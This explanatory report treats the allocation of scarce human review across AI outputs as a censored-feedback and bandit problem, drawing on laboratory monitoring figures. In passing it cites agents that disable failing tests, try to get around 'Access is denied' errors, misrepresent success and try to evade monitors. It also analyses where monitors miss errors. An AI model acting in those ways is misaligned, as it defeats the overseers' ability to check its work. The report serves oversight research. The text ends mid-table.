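# Allocating limited human review across AI outputs when only reviewed outputs are labelled

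## The review budget and what it can be spent on

Allocating human review means deciding which of an AI system's outputs people should check when they can check only a small share. Here, an output is anything the system produces that a person could check, such as an answer to a customer, a change to a program, or an action an agent takes on a computer. An error is an output that a competent reviewer would judge wrong or harmful. The review budget is the fixed number of reviews, or hours of reviewing, available in a period such as a week.

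Allocating review is difficult because people usually learn whether an output was an error only if somebody reviews it. Statisticians call this condition censored feedback, or selective labels. A firm whose coding agent quietly disables a failing test may hear nothing about it, whereas a delivery firm hears from customers whose parcels fail to arrive. Each review gives reviewers a chance to catch an error now and a label that can improve later choices, but the output that is best for one purpose is often of little use for the other. Tax authorities choosing returns to audit and border officials choosing travellers to test for a virus work under much the same condition, and researchers have studied it more thoroughly in those settings than in AI.

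### The review loop

Review runs as a loop:

1. Outputs arrive in streams. A stream is a group of outputs that the organisation treats alike for allocation, such as one type of task, one customer or one version of the model.
2. A monitor, which is an automatic classifier and often itself a language model, gives each output a score: an estimate of how likely that output is to be an error.
3. A policy selects outputs until the budget runs out. A policy is any rule that turns scores and past results into choices. "Read the 200 highest scores" is one, and so is "draw 200 at random".
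4. People review the selected outputs and label each one as an error or as fine.
5. The labels go back in. Engineers retrain the monitor on them or move its threshold, and the policy revises its estimate of how often each stream goes wrong.

OpenAI's oversight of its internal coding agents works roughly this way. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, that examines each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people. In one such case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its instructions and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop. People can therefore use a label to change the system that produces the outputs as well as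 the monitor, and that change can make the error rate a policy has learned out of date.

The third step is the weak point because outputs that the policy doesn't select keep their scores but never get labels. The monitor and the policy therefore learn only from outputs they selected, which may be quite different from the rest.

### How few outputs people read

Two AI laboratories have published enough to show how small the review budget is in practice. Both count transcripts or trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in one session, and each record can be treated as one output.

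Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week from internal use of its models, and people read about 50 of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in November, combines these figures from separate Anthropic publications. The 50 comes from the company's August risk report. A security commentator's reading of that document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same figure and explains that these are the cases left after a second automatic stage filters out false positives. *Handoff* cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for the flagging rate of one to two transcripts per thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about one in 2,000 flagged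 transcripts, and one in every one to two million overall.

That estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts only dedicated safety review. It leaves out, for example, an engineer reading code that an agent has just written for her.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 of them, or between 0.001% and 0.01%, set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to people for review. None set off an alert at the highest level. According to IT Brief UK, many of the 1,000 came from staff who were deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. The total works out to about 46 a week, which is close to Anthropic's 50, but OpenAI's figure counts alerts that a monitor escalated, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read.

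Better filters alone will not reduce the volume to what people can read. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during evaluations and other runs, a first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. At 50 a week, people would have needed about 3,500 years to review those. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them instead.

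### Four streams and 200 reviews

A hypothetical company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a week, in four streams of 2,500. The company can review 200 outputs a week. The streams have very different error rates, which the company does not know.

| Stream | Outputs a week | Error rate | Errors a week | Errors found with 50 reviews | Errors found with 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0.2% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
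| B | 2,500 | 1% | 25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 2,500 | 2% | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2,500 | 8% | 200 | 4 | 16 |

The last two columns are averages that assume reviewers draw outputs at random within a stream and recognise every error they see, although real reviewers tire and disagree. If the company splits its budget evenly, with 50 reviews in each stream, it finds an average of 5.6 of the week's 280 errors. If it puts all 200 reviews into stream D, it finds 16, nearly three times as many for the same hours of work. The company only needs to know which stream to pick.

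A budget of 2% of outputs is much larger than the laboratories' figures. The error rates are more realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, found severe cases of misrepresented success and severe attempts to get around a monitor, each in around 2% of sessions. Stream C could be a coding agent of that kind.

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler has a fixed number of coins to play on several machines, called arms, whose payout rates are unknown. In the company's case, the arms are the four streams and each review is a coin. The reward is what a coin returns. The simplest reward is 1 when a review finds an error and 0 when it does not, which makes the "best" arm the stream that goes wrong most often.

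Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy someone could choose if they knew the unknown quantities in advance. Someone who knew the four error rates, but not which individual outputs were wrong, would put every review into stream D and expect to find 16 errors a week, so the even split has an expected regret of 10.4 errors a week. A reviewer who knew which outputs were wrong would find 200 errors with 200 reviews, but no policy that chooses only between streams could come close to that.

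Exploration means reviewing an output to learn from its label, even though other outputs look more likely to be errors. Exploitation means reviewing the outputs that look most likely to be errors so far. Suppose the company already suspects stream D, puts 160 reviews there and spreads the other 40 evenly over all four streams. It then expects to find 13.9 errors a week, which is 2.1 fewer than if it had put every review into D. But it also reads ten outputs a week from each of the other streams, so it has some chance of noticing if stream B deteriorates after a model update. Whether this is worth finding 2.1 fewer errors a week depends on how likely such a change is and how long it would otherwise go unnoticed.

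Three more terms come from classification, the branch of machine learning that sorts items into categories. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are errors, here 280 in 10,000, or 2.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when the base rate is this low, because a monitor that flagged nothing would still be right 97.2% of the time. Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that get flagged. If the company's monitor flags 400 outputs in a week and 120 of them are errors, its precision is 30% and its recall is 120 out of 280, or 43%.

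The company can estimate the precision with little reviewing, by reading a random sample of the flagged outputs and counting the errors. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on the 160 errors that the monitor missed. Nobody is reading the 9,600 unflagged outputs that include these errors, and only one in 60 of those outputs is an error.

OpenAI says that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its own monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. It reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but those were presumably the conspicuous ones, so this is little evidence that it catches the rest. Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which known errors, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, are planted throughout the agents' activity and testers count how many get past both the monitors and the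 human reviewers. This would measure recall, though only for the sorts of error that the testers thought to plant.

### Four aims of a review

The arithmetic above counts a review as useful if it finds an error. Organisations also review for other reasons, and the best use of the 200 reviews depends on the reason.

Discovery is the aim of finding as many errors, or as much harm, as the budget allows. Reviewers would find the most errors in stream D, by reviewing the outputs with the highest monitor scores if those scores help predict errors. But if an error in stream A did a hundred times the damage of an error in stream D, a random review in A would uncover more harm on average, even though only one review in 500 would find an error.

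Measurement means estimating error rates accurately, for instance to decide whether a model is fit for release or whether last month's fix worked. It needs reviews in every stream, including those where reviewers expect to find no errors. It also needs random selection, with a known probability for each output, so that the analyst can use the sample to estimate the error rate across all outputs. Two hundred random reviews in stream D would estimate D's error rate to within roughly four percentage points, but would give no estimate for the other three streams, which hold 80 of the week's 280 errors.

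Labels are useful for training the monitor if they change its future scores. Reviewing an output that the monitor already rates as 99% likely to be an error is a very good way to find an error, but confirming it barely improves the monitor. Labels are usually more useful for outputs scored near 50%, or of a kind that was rare in the monitor's training data. Many of these outputs will turn out to be fine, so a week of reviews that greatly improves the monitor may look unproductive to a manager who counts errors found.

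Stopping an action before it takes effect is the only use of review that depends on when the review happens. If a reviewer establishes on Friday that an agent wrongly deleted a database on Tuesday, the review still uncovers a failure, adds a data point and produces a training label, but it is too late to prevent the deletion.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with coding agents, 12 of them from a single company. They found at least four forms of oversight: setting limits before instructing the agent, planning the work with it, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result afterwards. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common each form is. But the interviews do show that human attention also goes to oversight before and during the agent's work, whereas the laboratories'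 volumes mostly describe review afterwards. This earlier oversight can prevent damage that a later review could only record.

How quickly a person must review an output depends on what the review is for. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. At Anthropic, reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a deployment. A week is fast enough to find errors, estimate their rate or train a monitor, but even 18 minutes is slow for stopping an agent that is already deleting files.

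A company that wants to be able to stop an action therefore has to hold it until a reviewer approves it. It will reserve this for actions that it cannot undo, even where errors are rare. It also cannot freely choose when to do these reviews. Two hundred reviews a week is five an hour over a 40-hour week, but an agent that asks for approval at three in the morning must either wait or go ahead without it. Surges cause longer delays. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which people would need almost two years to clear at 50 reviews a week. They concede that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that it could do so enough.

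One review can serve several aims. A random draw from stream D has an 8% chance of finding an error, and its label helps to estimate D's error rate and can be used to train the monitor. Reviews serve fewer of these aims as selection becomes more targeted. Reading the 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic's automatic stages select from 100,000 flags is a sensible way to look for serious problems, but it cannot show how many errors are in the tens of millions of transcripts that no monitor flagged.

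## Why labels that come only from review mislead

Let Y be 1 if an output is an error and 0 if it is fine, whether or not anybody reviews it. Let Z, the selection indicator, be 1 if somebody reviews the output and 0 otherwise. Under censored feedback, the organisation learns Y only where Z is 1, and Z depends partly on the labels from earlier reviews. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as the product ZY. This product is 0 both for outputs that a reviewer found to be fine and for outputs that nobody reviewed, so anyone using a database that stores it without Z can't tell the two apart.

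Labels that come only from review mislead mainly because earlier labels affect which outputs are reviewed next. If the reviewed outputs from one stream happen to contain unusually few errors, the stream's estimated error rate falls, and it then receives fewer of the reviews that could correct the estimate.

### Other ways for a label to go missing

If a database fault wipes a tenth of the labels at random, the remaining labels are still typical of the lost ones, and the company loses only some precision. Statisticians call such labels missing completely at random. A weaker condition, called missing at random, allows the chance of a missing label to depend on recorded information, such as the monitor score. It requires that, among outputs with the same recorded information, the reviewed ones are typical of the unreviewed ones. Whether censored feedback meets this condition depends on how people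 and monitors choose which outputs to review.

In *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship*, Guinet, Amin and Jaillet (2023) study a model in which, after the policy chooses an arm, an independent coin flip decides whether the feedback arrives. The probability may differ between arms. They show that UCB's regret guarantee is roughly the same as in an uncensored problem with more arms, where each real arm counts as 1 divided by its chance of returning feedback. If reviewers gave a usable verdict only half the time in all four streams of the running example, the company would face the equivalent of eight streams. Learning would be slower, but the policy would still get labels from whichever stream it chose.

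Recent work on resource allocation uses "censored" in another sense. *Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* (Verma, 2021) studies "censored semi-bandits", where feedback disappears when an activity receives too little of the resource, as when a police patrol is too small to find anything. *Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback* (Montanari, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second cause of failure. An arm gives a reward only if it happens to be active and its share of the budget exceeds a hidden threshold, so a failure could mean that the arm was inactive or that it received too little. Similarly, if a reviewer spends ten minutes on a code change with a hidden backdoor that takes an hour to find, the clean verdict could mean that the code is fine or that the reviewer stopped too soon. This section assumes that every review gives the right label, so the problem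 comes entirely from outputs that nobody reviews.

### Greedy lock-in

A greedy policy sends each review to the stream with the highest error rate observed so far. Suppose the company from the running example starts with ten random reviews in each stream and then follows this policy.

| Stream | True error rate | Chance that ten reviews find no error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| B | 1% | 90.4% |
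| C | 2% | 81.7% |
| D | 8% | 43.4% |

Stream D, the worst of the four, shows no errors in review 43% of the time. The chance that A, B and C all show none is 0.980 × 0.904 × 0.817, or 72%, so at least one of them shows an error 28% of the time. The probability that D shows no errors while another stream does is therefore 43% × 28%, or about 12%.

In that case the greedy policy never returns to D, whose observed error rate is 0 out of 10. Once reviewers find an error in another stream, that stream's observed rate may fall with more review, perhaps from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, but it can never reach zero. D therefore stays at the bottom of the ranking however long the company goes on reviewing.

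There is also a 31% chance that no stream shows an error in the opening reviews. If the company then breaks ties at random, one review at a time, it gives every later review to the first stream that produces an error. That stream is D about 71% of the time and one of the others 29% of the time, which adds another 9 percentage points to the chance that the company stops reviewing D. Altogether, the company permanently stops reviewing its worst stream in roughly one case in five. It then finds at most four errors a week on average, instead of the 16 it could find.

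Nothing in the company's records would look wrong. If it has settled on stream C, its estimate of C's error rate becomes more accurate every week, while D's record still consists of ten clean reviews. Those reviews are very weak evidence because, at the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only error rates above about 26%. A greedy policy doesn't account for this because it compares only the estimates, not the number of reviews behind each one.

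The same mechanism biases the averages the company would report. When early reviews make D look worse than it is, the policy sends it more reviews and the estimate comes down, but when they make D look better than it is, the policy stops reviewing it and the estimate stays too low. If D's estimate ends at zero in 21% of cases and at the true 8% in the rest, it averages 6.3% over many repetitions, even though reviewers made no labelling mistakes.

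Lengthening the opening phase from ten reviews per stream to 50 reduces the chance of this kind of lock-in to a little over 1%. But that protects the company only while the error rates stay the same. If a model update in the tenth week raises stream B's error rate from 1% to 20%, a company using a greedy policy that settled on D in the first week will review nothing in B and so will not detect the change. UCB and Thompson sampling deal with lock-in by accounting for the uncertainty in each estimate, so that a stream with few reviews can still receive more.

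### A monitor retrained on its own selections

A monitor's scores for individual outputs can also keep its misses from being corrected. Suppose it gives a low score to code changes in which an agent has deleted a failing test. Reviewers read only the 200 highest-scoring outputs, so they never see these changes, and the next round of training contains no example that would raise the score. Outputs that the monitor wrongly flags do get reviewed, and their labels train it to flag fewer of that kind. Retraining therefore corrects false alarms but not misses, so precision may improve month after month while recall stays poor or gets worse.

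Retraining does more harm if engineers record unreviewed outputs as fine. Suppose the company uses all 200 of a week's reviews on randomly chosen outputs from stream D and finds 16 errors. The other 2,300 outputs in D contain 184 more. If these are recorded as fine in the training data, D's error rate there is 0.64% instead of the true 8%. Streams A, B and C appear to have no errors, so a monitor that fits this data well learns to miss errors.

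In a presentation on lending, hiring and similar decisions, IBM Research (2021) says the most common approach is to update a model only on the accepted cases, and warns that this approach may be suboptimal because of censoring. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) briefly mentions a well-known example from policing. Police discover crimes only where they patrol. If a model sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, the patrols add to the record there, and the model sends still more. An AI company would create the same loop if it allocated review by the number of errors found in each stream, without dividing by the number of reviews.

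### Selection on information that nobody recorded

People often choose what to review for reasons that are never logged. For example, an engineer mentions over lunch that yesterday's session went oddly, and a colleague opens that transcript. Suppose 100 outputs all have a monitor score of 0.3. Reviewers open 20 of them for reasons like this and find 12 errors, while the 80 they don't open contain 4. The true error rate at that score is 16%, but the rate among the labelled cases is 60%. Adjusting for the score can't remove this gap because all 100 outputs have the same score.

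Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied this difficulty in bail decisions. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return. The judge also notices things missing from the file, such as the defendant's behavior in court. Released defendants may therefore be safer than jailed defendants with identical files, so an algorithm tested only on the released ones may look better than it is.

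Their method of evaluation, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 of the defendants, and the analyst wants to test an algorithm that would release 80. The analyst takes the 90 whose outcomes are known, removes the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. The analyst can then compare that count with the count for a stricter judge who released 80 out of 100, without guessing what the jailed defendants would have done. The comparison is fair if the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so that both judges see a similar mix of defendants.

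*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and reports that studies using it found algorithms that reduce reoffending more than some judges do. The paper makes the idea more formal by treating the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, which affects whether a label appears but does not directly affect the outcome.

A company could use contraction if it assigns outputs at random to several people, who each choose which ones to review. Suppose the person who reviews the most opens 100 of her 1,000 outputs, and a colleague opens 20 of his. To test a monitor with a budget of 20, the analyst has it rank her 100, counts the errors in its top 20, and compares that count with the number of errors the colleague found. This tests the monitor only on outputs she opened, so the analyst can't use it to judge how the monitor would handle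 the other 900. A company can't use contraction if one automatic monitor makes every selection, because all outputs are then selected with the same leniency.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. For example, if every experienced reviewer skipped changes to a certain log file, the company would label those changes as fine. This is sensible when the consistency comes from expertise, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, the training data will include problems labelled as fine.

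The problem is harder in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable outcome. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Missing labels are easier to recover in AI review because an agent's unreviewed transcript usually still exists and a reviewer can read it later, whereas no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. A company that keeps its logs can therefore review a random sample of last quarter's unreviewed outputs, although it is too late to prevent any damage they did.

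### When the missing labels are recoverable

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives two conditions under which the labelled cases are enough to answer the analyst's question about all cases. The first is that labels are missing at random given the record. The second is strict overlap, which means that every kind of output has a chance of selection above some fixed positive number. Without the first condition, the analyst can sometimes still work out a range of possible answers.

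Logged, randomised selection meets both conditions. The company gives each output a known, non-zero probability of review and uses a random number generator to decide which outputs to review. It must record each probability at the time and store it with the result, since it may not be able to reconstruct the probability after retraining the monitor. An output selected with probability 1 in 50 can then stand for 50 outputs like it, which is the idea behind inverse-probability weighting. Picking transcripts "at random" by scrolling and clicking does not meet the conditions, because nobody knows the probabilities and they may depend on what catches the reviewer's attention.

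A fixed top-k rule, such as "review the 200 highest scores", meets the first condition because selection depends only on the recorded scores. It fails the second because every output below the cutoff has zero probability of selection, and no weighting can make the reviewed outputs represent those below it.

Suppose reviewers following such a rule find 16 errors in 200 reviews. The company's records would be the same whether the other 9,800 outputs contained no errors or were all errors, so on the records alone, the base rate could be anything from 0.16% to 98.16%. If the company assumes that outputs with lower scores go wrong no more often than the ones it reviewed, the upper limit drops to 8%. But that assumption depends on trusting the monitor, whose reliability is in question.

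The analyst has to extrapolate to get a single number. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that learning without overlap typically needs strong assumptions about the form of the relationship. For example, an analyst might fit a curve to outputs scored between 0.7 and 1 and extend it to those scored 0.05, but the fit in the upper range is no evidence that the curve is right in the lower one.

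Wei describes a related result by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues on learning new decision rules from data collected under an old rule. If the old rule was deterministic, such as a cutoff on a model's score, every later rule learned from that data may repeat its omissions. The best rule can be learned if the old rule made random choices and gave every group some chance of selection.

The company could repair its top-k rule by reviewing the 180 highest-scoring outputs and drawing the last 20 reviews at random from the remaining 9,820. Suppose the top 180 contain 80 errors, leaving 200 among the rest. The 20 random reviews would then find 0.4 errors a week on average, and none in about two weeks out of three. In principle, the company can now estimate the error rate among the lower-scoring outputs, but it needs many weeks of samples to do so with any precision.

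At a laboratory's scale, the sample is too small. If Anthropic drew all of its roughly 50 weekly reviews at random from 50 million or more transcripts, each transcript would have a non-zero chance of selection. But even if all 50 reviews were clean, they would rule out only error rates above about 6% at the 95% confidence level, and the failures that the laboratory most wants to find are far rarer than that.

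### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a closely related problem that computer scientists have studied since. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a version in which a worker in a packing plant looks at apples one by one and tries to pick out the bad ones. Tasting an apple reveals whether it is bad, but a tasted apple can't go to market. The worker learns nothing from an apple let through untasted. Apple tasting is a form of online classification, in which a learner must sort items as they arrive, but only one of its two predictions reveals the true label. If tasting stands for review and bad apples stand for errors, the problem is censored feedback at the level of single outputs.

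Helmbold and colleagues (2000) showed how to convert a learner built for full feedback into an apple taster. Suppose the learner would make at most F false alarms and M misses over T apples. The taster follows the learner, but also tastes a random fraction q of the apples it would otherwise let through. These extra tastings waste at most about qT apples. A mistake that the learner would have corrected after one miss now recurs about 1/q times before a random tasting exposes it, so the taster makes about M/q misses. The sum qT + M/q is smallest when q is √(M/T), and the expected number of mistakes is then at most F + 2√(TM).

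With 10,000 outputs and M equal to 4, the best q is 2% and the second term is 400, compared with four misses under full feedback. Censoring therefore adds a lot of regret, but a hundred times as many outputs bring only ten times the regret, so the average regret per output shrinks towards zero. Grant and Leslie place apple tasting in a wider theory of learning from incomplete feedback, which sorts problems into "trivial", "easy", "hard" and "hopeless". Apple tasting is "easy", with regret of order √T, though they add that this does not make an optimal algorithm easy to design.

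*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows what makes one task harder than another. The learner chooses among a set of candidate rules, such as "outputs that delete tests are errors". If none of the rules has to be perfect, the regret against the best of them lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary could force even if the learner had full feedback.

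When one of the rules is exactly right, they find that the number of mistakes can only stay constant, grow like √T, or grow in proportion to T. Which of these happens depends on a quantity they call the effective width. Suppose an adversary presents outputs so that each label always remains possible under some candidate rule, until w errors have occurred. The effective width is the smallest w for which such a sequence cannot go on for ever. A width of 1 gives a constant number of mistakes, a larger finite width gives √T, and an infinite width gives T.

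An example from work on apple tasting, where only reviewed outputs are labelled, concerns rare errors. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of output and exactly one is an error. With full feedback, a learner can call everything fine until the bad kind appears, and that one mistake tells it the answer. Under apple tasting it would never learn of that mistake, and its expected mistakes over T outputs grow like √T. If instead every kind of output is an error except one, the learner can review everything and will know the answer once it meets the exception. The two tasks are equally easy with full feedback, but when only reviewed outputs are labelled, rare errors are hard to learn about because the learner naturally guesses that an output is fine and so gets no label.

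Learning in this model does not require randomness. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, built a learner that makes no random choices. When one of the rules is exactly right, it succeeds wherever a randomised learner can, with a slightly worse bound on its mistakes. It still has to taste apples that a greedy learner would let through. Logged probabilities are needed for measurement, because a deterministic schedule of exploratory reviews can improve a classifier without giving the analyst any weights for estimating an error rate.

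In these models the learner doesn't control the order in which outputs arrive, but a company with a week's outputs in a database can choose where to start. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 5 November 2026) analyses a learner that sees all n items at once and chooses their order. When one rule is exactly right, the paper finds four possible growth rates instead of three: a constant, roughly √n, n itself, and a new one that grows without limit but no faster than the logarithm of n.

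Choosing the order therefore helps with some tasks, but not when errors can be isolated. If an error resembles nothing else, the learner has no reason to look in one place before another. Devale and colleagues use a measure called the star number, which is the size of the largest set of items for which one candidate rule marks no errors and, for each item, another rule marks only that item as an error. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, and the task is learnable at all, the rate remains about √n.

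### When to give up on a stream

Wei solves a simpler problem exactly. All outputs are alike, so there is a single unknown error rate and nothing to distinguish one output from the next. Wei writes about accepting loan applicants; in terms of review, each review costs c, finding an error is worth 1, and skipping an output costs nothing and reveals nothing. The company's belief about the error rate consists of two numbers: n, the reviews so far, and s, the errors they found, with some imaginary reviews added at the start to represent its initial opinion. The estimated error rate p is s/n. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per output. The value of being in a given state is then

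V(n, s) = max{ 0, p − c + γ[ p V(n+1, s+1) + (1 − p) V(n+1, s) ] }.

The zero is the value of stopping. The term p − c is the expected gain from the next review, and the bracket is the value of what the company will know afterwards, averaged over the two possible labels. The best policy is to keep reviewing while p is above a threshold that depends on n. The threshold starts below c and rises towards it as labels accumulate, so an optimal reviewer accepts an expected loss on the next review early on, when a single label can still change her decision about whether to continue.

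For example, suppose a review costs 0.05, so reviewing is worthwhile if more than one output in 20 is an error, and γ is 0.99. The company's initial opinion is equivalent to having seen one error in 20 reviews. After ten clean reviews, its estimate is 1 in 30, or 3.3%, and a greedy company stops because the next review loses 0.017 on average. But if that review finds an error, the estimate rises to 2 in 31, or 6.5%, and reviewing becomes worthwhile indefinitely. The chance of this is worth 0.048, more than the expected loss, so the company should continue. A company that looks only one step ahead in this way would stop after 15 clean reviews. The full recursion also counts what later reviews could reveal, so it never stops sooner.

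Once an optimal policy stops reviewing a stream, it never resumes, because no new label can arrive to change the belief about that stream. A stream with an 8% error rate produces 15 clean reviews in a row 29% of the time, so even an optimal policy can abandon a stream that deserved attention. The policy runs that risk because future rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.99, an error found 100 outputs from now counts for only 37% as much as one found today. When Wei maximises the undiscounted long-run average instead, the optimal policy keeps a positive chance of review in every state, however bad the evidence looks, because any finite loss from learning is negligible over an infinite future. The theorem does not specify the size of that chance. An organisation that expects to run its system for years, and whose error rates may shift, is closer to the undiscounted case, although Wei's model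 assumes a constant error rate.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, extends the discounted solution to cases that fall into a finite number of groups. The best policy runs a separate copy of the single-group policy for each group. In the running example, each of the four streams would have its own review count, estimate and stopping point.

That separation no longer holds under a fixed budget. Wei and the work on apple tasting penalise each review or each mistake but don't limit the number of reviews. Four separate policies might all recommend continuing in the same week, when 10,000 outputs are waiting and only 200 can be reviewed. Randomly reviewing 2% of outputs, as in the example above, would use all 200 reviews and leave none for outputs that the monitor flags.

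When the number of reviews is capped, using a review on one output means giving up its best alternative use. An exploratory review in stream B has a 1% chance of finding an error, while the same review in stream D would have an 8% chance, so choosing B finds 0.07 fewer errors on average. The company cannot calculate this difference beforehand because it doesn't know the error rate in either stream. The right threshold for each stream therefore depends on what the company believes about all the others. If the number of outputs rises tenfold and the budget stays at 200 reviews, the company also has to learn about ten times as much activity from the same number of labels.

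### Complaints and incidents

Some labels arrive without a review. A customer complains about a wrong answer, or a service goes down and engineers trace the fault to an agent's change. These labels use little of the review budget and can reveal errors in streams that the policy no longer selects for review. But they come almost entirely from outputs that went wrong. Customers rarely write in to confirm a correct answer, and an output that draws no complaint may still be wrong.

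Machine learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning, where some of the positive cases (here, the errors) have labels and everything else has none. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers cases where the chance of a label depends on the item's features. In its example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and on how severe the symptoms are. The survey defines the propensity score e(x) as the probability that a positive case with features x gets a label.

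The probability that an error gets reported is likely to vary enormously across AI outputs. Suppose stream D is answers to customers, who complain about 10% of the errors, and stream C is code changes, where only 1% of errors cause an incident that someone traces back to them. D's 200 weekly errors then produce 20 complaints, and C's 50 produce one incident every two weeks. D has four times as many errors as C but 40 times as many reports. A company that allocated its 200 reviews in proportion to reports would give C about five of them, and a monitor trained on the reports would get good at recognising errors that customers notice anyway. Errors that someone has hidden, or that do their damage slowly, would hardly appear in the reports. OpenAI's check of its monitor against interactions that employees had reported has the same weakness.

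Changes in the number of complaints over time are also hard to interpret. Complaints could double because errors doubled or because the company added a "report a problem" button. Some complaints are about outputs that a competent reviewer would call fine, so the company has to use some of its reviews to check complaints before treating them as labels.

Random reviews can show how many errors go unreported. If the company reviews 200 random outputs from D over some period and finds 16 errors, it can check how many of those 16 had already drawn a complaint. If two had, it would estimate that one in eight errors draws a complaint, so 20 complaints a week would suggest about 160 errors a week, when the true number is 200. If only one had, the estimate would be 320.

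## What one more review is worth

A company can compare possible reviews by estimating how much harm each would prevent. This depends on the probability p that the output is an error, the harm h that the error would do if it stood, the probability s that a reviewer notices the error and can still correct it, and the minutes t that the review takes. The value of the review is p × h × s, and its value per minute is

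v = (p × h × s) / t.

Suppose the monitor gives a score of 0.60 to an answer that a customer has already received, and 0.10 to a code change that engineers have not yet merged. For now, assume both scores are accurate probabilities. A wrong answer costs £20, and a correction would come in time in only a quarter of cases. A faulty code change costs £500, and a reviewer would catch and fix it 80% of the time. The answer takes three minutes to review and the code change takes ten.

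Reviewing the answer is worth 0.60 × £20 × 0.25 = £3, or £1 a minute. Reviewing the code change is worth 0.10 × £500 × 0.80 = £40, or £4 a minute. The company should review the code change first, even though the answer is six times as likely to be wrong. If engineers had already merged the change and could undo the damage only one time in 20, reviewing it would be worth £2.50, or 25p a minute, and the answer should go first.

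### Filling the budget

The company sorts the outputs by value per minute and works down the list until its time budget runs out. If every review takes equally long, no other selection prevents more expected harm. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove a version of this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. With k reviews, the best choice is the k cases with the largest expected savings, leaving out any with a negative saving. A saving can be negative because it is net of the cost of the review and the harm from reviewers' own mistakes.

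If review times differ, choosing the best set of reviews is a knapsack problem, and sorting by value per minute is only a good approximation. For example, with ten minutes left, a three-minute review worth £9 ranks above a ten-minute review worth £20, but doing it first leaves only seven minutes, which is too short for the other. The loss is at most the value of the first review that no longer fits, which is small compared with the total value of a week's reviews.

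The value per minute of the last review that fits is, in effect, what a minute of a reviewer's time is worth. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose reviews compete with its other work. As the queue grows, each minute becomes worth more, and the team should raise the risk threshold above which it reviews an output. An overloaded team that allocates its time sensibly will therefore let more doubtful outputs through. The threshold should be lower when escaped errors do more harm.

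Reviewers also choose how long to spend on each output. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts with planted errors. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test counted a full check as 27 minutes, or about three minutes a lookup. If the drafts are equally risky, a reviewer with 27 minutes would therefore catch nearly three times as many errors by giving nine drafts one lookup each as by checking one draft fully. These rates come from only 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort, and short checks would miss a well-hidden backdoor.

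### Three rankings of the same outputs

The company could also ignore harm and cost, and rank outputs by monitor score or by how uncertain the monitor is (how close the score is to 0.5). The three rankings can disagree completely, as they do if we add an invoice and a file deletion to the two outputs above.

| Output | Score | Harm | Chance of catching and correcting | Minutes | Value per minute | Rank by score | Rank by uncertainty | Rank by value |
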